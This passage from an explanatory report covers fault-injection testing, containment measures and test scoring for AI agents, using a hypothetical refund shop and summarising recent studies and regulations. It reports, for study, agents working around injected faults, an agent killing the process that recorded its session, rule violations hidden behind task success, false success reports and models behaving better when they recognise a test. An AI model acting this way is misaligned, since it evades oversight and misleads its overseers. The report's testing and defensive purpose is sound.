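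A Netflix viewer whose video doesn't start can try again, but the shop may never recover a wrong payment. The shop should therefore check that the safeguards work on a copy of its system first, and then inject into production only faults whose worst likely result is a delay. It also needs to test on a larger share of its traffic than Netflix does, because one per cent of its claims is only six an hour, whereas a whole compartment handles 60.

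A copy has its own risks, because an agent that encounters an injected fault may look for a way around it, as the model with Anthropic's practice form did. The shop's copy should have no network route to live systems, and its credentials should not work on them.

### Measuring the result

Suppose that at 10:00 a tester starts using one compartment's copied token to send false refunds in the test copy of the system. An alarm goes off at 10:04, and the payment tool starts rejecting the token at 10:06. By 11:30, staff have settled the last interrupted claim and the compartment is back in normal mode. During those 90 minutes, 900 legitimate claims arrive.

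| Measure | Definition | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action to the first alarm about it | 4 minutes |
| Time to contain | From that alarm until no more harmful actions can take effect | 2 minutes |
| Actual against intended blast radius | What the fault affected, compared with what the limits should allow | $280 in two compartments, against at most $360 in one |
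| Share of work kept safely | Legitimate work completed correctly and on time, without redoing it | 810 of 900 claims, or 90% |
| Time to recover | From containment until normal operation resumes and all interrupted work is settled | 84 minutes |
| Unnecessary switches | Changes to a degraded mode when nothing is wrong | 3 in a week without faults |

The first two times add up to the exposure window, which is six minutes here. Measuring them separately shows the shop whether it needs a better alarm or a faster way to revoke tokens. The shop also needs to break down the blast radius by compartment. The $280 loss is below the $360 limit, but some of it came from a compartment that the token should not have been able to reach, so the isolation between compartments has failed.

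Detecting a fault doesn't guarantee recovery. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) tested a chain of language-model steps on evidence that was incomplete, badly compressed or contradictory. None of the 112 correctly formatted outputs from the chain's escalation step counted as a recovery, a result the paper describes as detection without recovery.

To count unnecessary switches, the shop must also run the system without faults. *OpenSec* (2026), which tested four leading models as security responders on 40 simulated incidents each, shows why such a count matters. GPT-5.2 took some containment action in every incident, so a test that counted only contained threats would have given it a perfect score, but at least one action was wrong in 82.5% of the incidents. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, so their weakness was a lack of restraint.

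### Why task success is a misleading score

Suppose the shop tests two agents on 100 claims with a frozen ledger, and ten of the claims have been paid since the ledger froze. The first agent ignores the fault and pays all 100. The second detects that the ledger is old and passes every claim to staff. If success means that the customer has her money and the case is closed, the first agent scores 100%, despite making ten duplicate payments worth $400, and the second scores 0%.

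*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) checked whether agents that reached the correct final state had broken any rules on the way. About 27% of GPT-5's successes involved a violation, as did 76% of a Mistral model's successes in a retail test. The Mistral model had beaten Kimi K2 Thinking in that test, but when only successes without violations counted, Kimi scored 0.27 and Mistral 0.16.

Some of the hidden harm is permanent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found 65 unsafe actions in recorded runs, none of them necessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible. One agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the test still scored the task as solved. *EAST* (2026), which injects faults into simulated copies of robots, describes a robot that put something in the wrong place and then completed its task. EAST's monitor kept a record of the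 violation, so the run counted as both a task success and a safety failure.

The shop could adopt the scoring rule in *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which marks a run as compromised if the agent causes any verified harm, even if it finishes the task or later refuses to continue. Each risky task also has a harmless twin with the same workflow, and an agent that can't complete the twin gets no credit for avoiding harm in the risky version. The shop's first agent fails under this rule. The second passes only if it pays the 90 valid claims and rejects the ten duplicates when the ledger is working. An agent that always sends every claim to staff would fail the twin.

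### What recent studies measured

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of containment. Its system records which agents read which outputs. When an alarm identifies a bad output, the system finds every agent that used it, directly or through other agents. It can then pause all those agents, which is called full quarantine. Alternatively, it can calculate an optimised cut, the least disruptive set of blocks that separates the bad data from every protected action, using only blocks that can take effect in time.

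Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls in Google's A2A, a framework for connecting agents, in 42 runs with bad content. They counted a run as clean if no affected agent completed a protected action after the alarm.

| Control | Clean runs | Typical share of threatened work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
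| Airlock, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Rolling back to a checkpoint in LangGraph, another framework, left a clean state in all 18 runs, but only 16% of the work survived without being redone, and 25 external actions were repeated. The two versions of Airlock did not differ significantly in the ordinary tests. When a rogue agent spread its errors as fast as the test allowed, the optimised cut kept all the work and full quarantine kept 54%.

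The researchers also ran Airlock in a real building, where agents set lamps and posted announcements for meetings. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. Every model that read a false calendar entry treated it as true. After the alarm, the leading commercial models and Google's open Gemma 4 together made 75 wrong lamp changes and announcements in 20 runs without containment, and none with Airlock.

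These results provide little evidence about detection, because the researchers supplied the alarm in the main comparisons, in some cases less than a second after the fault. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in a separate test, but those faults involved agents exceeding explicit permissions or time limits. A wrong refund within the cap would be harder to catch. Containment also came too late to undo the effects of false information that agents had already taken in. In one service, a late alarm still stopped every wrong lamp command, but the assistant gave no correct answers because the false schedule was in its memory. With 63 sites reporting to one coordinator, records arrived up to 91 seconds late and only 1 of 22 runs was clean, but the system did not wrongly report that it had contained the fault.

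Most other fault-injection studies test whether agents finish their work or are misled. Iannillo and colleagues tested agents on multi-step tasks. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) has agents file issues and reports in a private installation of GitLab, a code management platform. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) plants false information in retail and airline tasks, and *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) combines tool faults with reworded requests.

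| Study | Size and models | Main result | What it shows about containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues | 1,350 runs; two open models from OpenAI | Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 | Little, because it scores the quality of the answer |
| *AgentFaultBench* | 1,944 planned runs; GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 | Recovery advice changed success by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points | Some, because it checks the final files and required steps |
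| *SSCBench* | 1,191 runs with faults; five agent setups | Of 44 runs that relied on a false fact and at some point showed contrary evidence, 17 showed it before the fact's first use | Some, because it traces when a false fact affects the agent |
| *ReliabilityBench* | 1,280 runs; Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | A simple agent recovered from 81% of faults, and one that reflected on its errors from 67% | Little, because it scores task completion |

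In Iannillo and colleagues' tests, the 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger share of its normal score under faults than the 20-billion-parameter version. Their scoring could also miss unsupported answers. In 27 of the 450 runs under the fault condition, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from its tools, and in 17 of those it never called a tool, so it never encountered a fault.

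*AgentFaultBench* is relevant to the shop's plan to give every error a permitted next step. In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini failed with advice but not with a neutral reminder, the agent hit a rate limit, received advice ending "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", and gave up without making another tool call. The study can't show which part of the advice caused this. In a separate experiment, a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also did worse with advice during bursts of server errors. The GPT-4o mini agents had stopped, reported the problem and left the data unchanged, which might be what a shop wants when money is involved. The benchmark still counts these runs as failures, but its scores aren't meant to replace an assessment of harm.

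He and his colleagues found a problem in interpreting such tests. Suppose an airline's tool reports that it has changed a booking when it hasn't. One agent checks the booking before telling the customer, sees no change and reports success anyway. Another tells the customer that the booking has been changed and checks it later. Both make the same false claim, but only the first ignores evidence it has already seen. A tester who wants to know whether an agent disregards warnings must record when the agent received each one.

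### What passing the tests proves

If n independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The shop's requirement of 300 sound proposals follows from this rule and supports an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials. A single successful recovery, such as the one in LogAct's crash test, rules out only failure rates above 95%. If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the shop can't count the other 299 trials towards a new total, because they tested the old version.

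A 1% bound allows a lot of harm. If the tested fault lasted a day and the agent mishandled it 1% of the time, 144 of its 14,400 payments would be affected.

Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose the shop injects ten different faults 30 times each. If every repetition of a fault ends the same way, the shop has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after no failures is 26%, not 1%. In *AgentFaultBench*, the harm that advice did to GPT-4o mini had a p-value of 0.016 when the nine tasks were treated as independent, which would usually count as significant. Grouping the tasks into the three types of incident they came from raised the p-value to 0.25.

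Test results can also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow can invalidate earlier evidence, and that engineers must retest whatever the change affects.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. An attacker won't pick faults at random, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If it recognises tests as often as GPT-6 Astra did, three hundred clean runs may show only that it behaves well in tests.

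The shop can avoid this problem when testing its limits by replacing the model with a script written to make the worst possible calls, such as paying the wrong card, using a revoked token or sending 1,200 refunds in a minute. A script behaves the same in a test as in real use, and the payment tool should reject those calls whatever sends them. The results will remain useful if the shop later changes its model but not the tool. Testers still have to vary the timing, because a cap that counts single calls correctly may miscount when many arrive at once.

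This approach can't show whether the real agent would notice a false claim or work around an error. To find that out, the shop needs to test the model itself in conditions as close to normal work as possible. If the agent behaves differently in small production drills than on the copy, the shop should give less weight to the results from the copy.

### Current requirements

Australia's standard for government use of agents, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced on 4 June, is the most specific of the current rules. Government bodies "must" test agents for robustness against unexpected inputs and ensure that the agents stay within their set constraints and access controls. They must also continuously monitor and test both individual agents and the whole system, and securely shut down agents they no longer use. Despite the word "must", the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical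 standard for Australian Government* describes itself as best-practice guidance that agencies are expected to apply. It also suggests letting agents evaluate their own output in a second round of reasoning, which is weak protection against a fault that affects both rounds.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to meet the first requirement. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The refund agent probably belongs to neither group.

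*NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned to adapt existing federal security controls to AI, including autonomous agents. In 2026, NIST published an initial draft of a testing method called TEVV-Athlon. Pan and colleagues write that evaluators using it set objectives, design tests for the particular setting, take measurements and then question the evidence.

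### What an assessor should ask to see

Someone assessing the refund agent can use these rules as a starting point, but needs more specific evidence than a statement that the system is "robust":

| Ask to see | What to check | Related rule or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's limits, in numbers | Whether software outside the model enforces them | Australia: constraints and access controls |
| All fault tests, including failed and abandoned ones | Whether the scoring separates harm from task completion | Australia: robustness tests; EU: Article 15 |
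| The six measures for each kind of fault | Whether the system raised the alarm or the tester supplied it | NIST draft: measurement |
| The number of trials and how they differed | Whether repeated runs were counted as independent | NIST draft: questioning the evidence |
| The exact versions tested | Whether the model, prompt, tools or rules have changed since | Australia: continuous testing |
| Records of a stop and restart drill | Whether old keys failed and helper agents stopped | Australia: secure shutdown; EU: fail-safe plans |

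If a company also offers proof that it follows a published framework for building trustworthy agents, the assessor should ask what evidence supports the framework. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) survey the field and propose a six-phase process with a decision point at each phase, but they state that nobody has yet tested it empirically. They also describe the severity ratings in their list of failures as their own illustrative judgements. Such a framework can help a team remember what to check, but following it doesn't show that a stolen token will stop working.

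The assessor should therefore also choose a fault from the shop's list and ask staff to inject it into the copy that day, using the versions now in production. Before the test, staff should be able to say which mode the agent will enter, how much it could lose and what will end the test.
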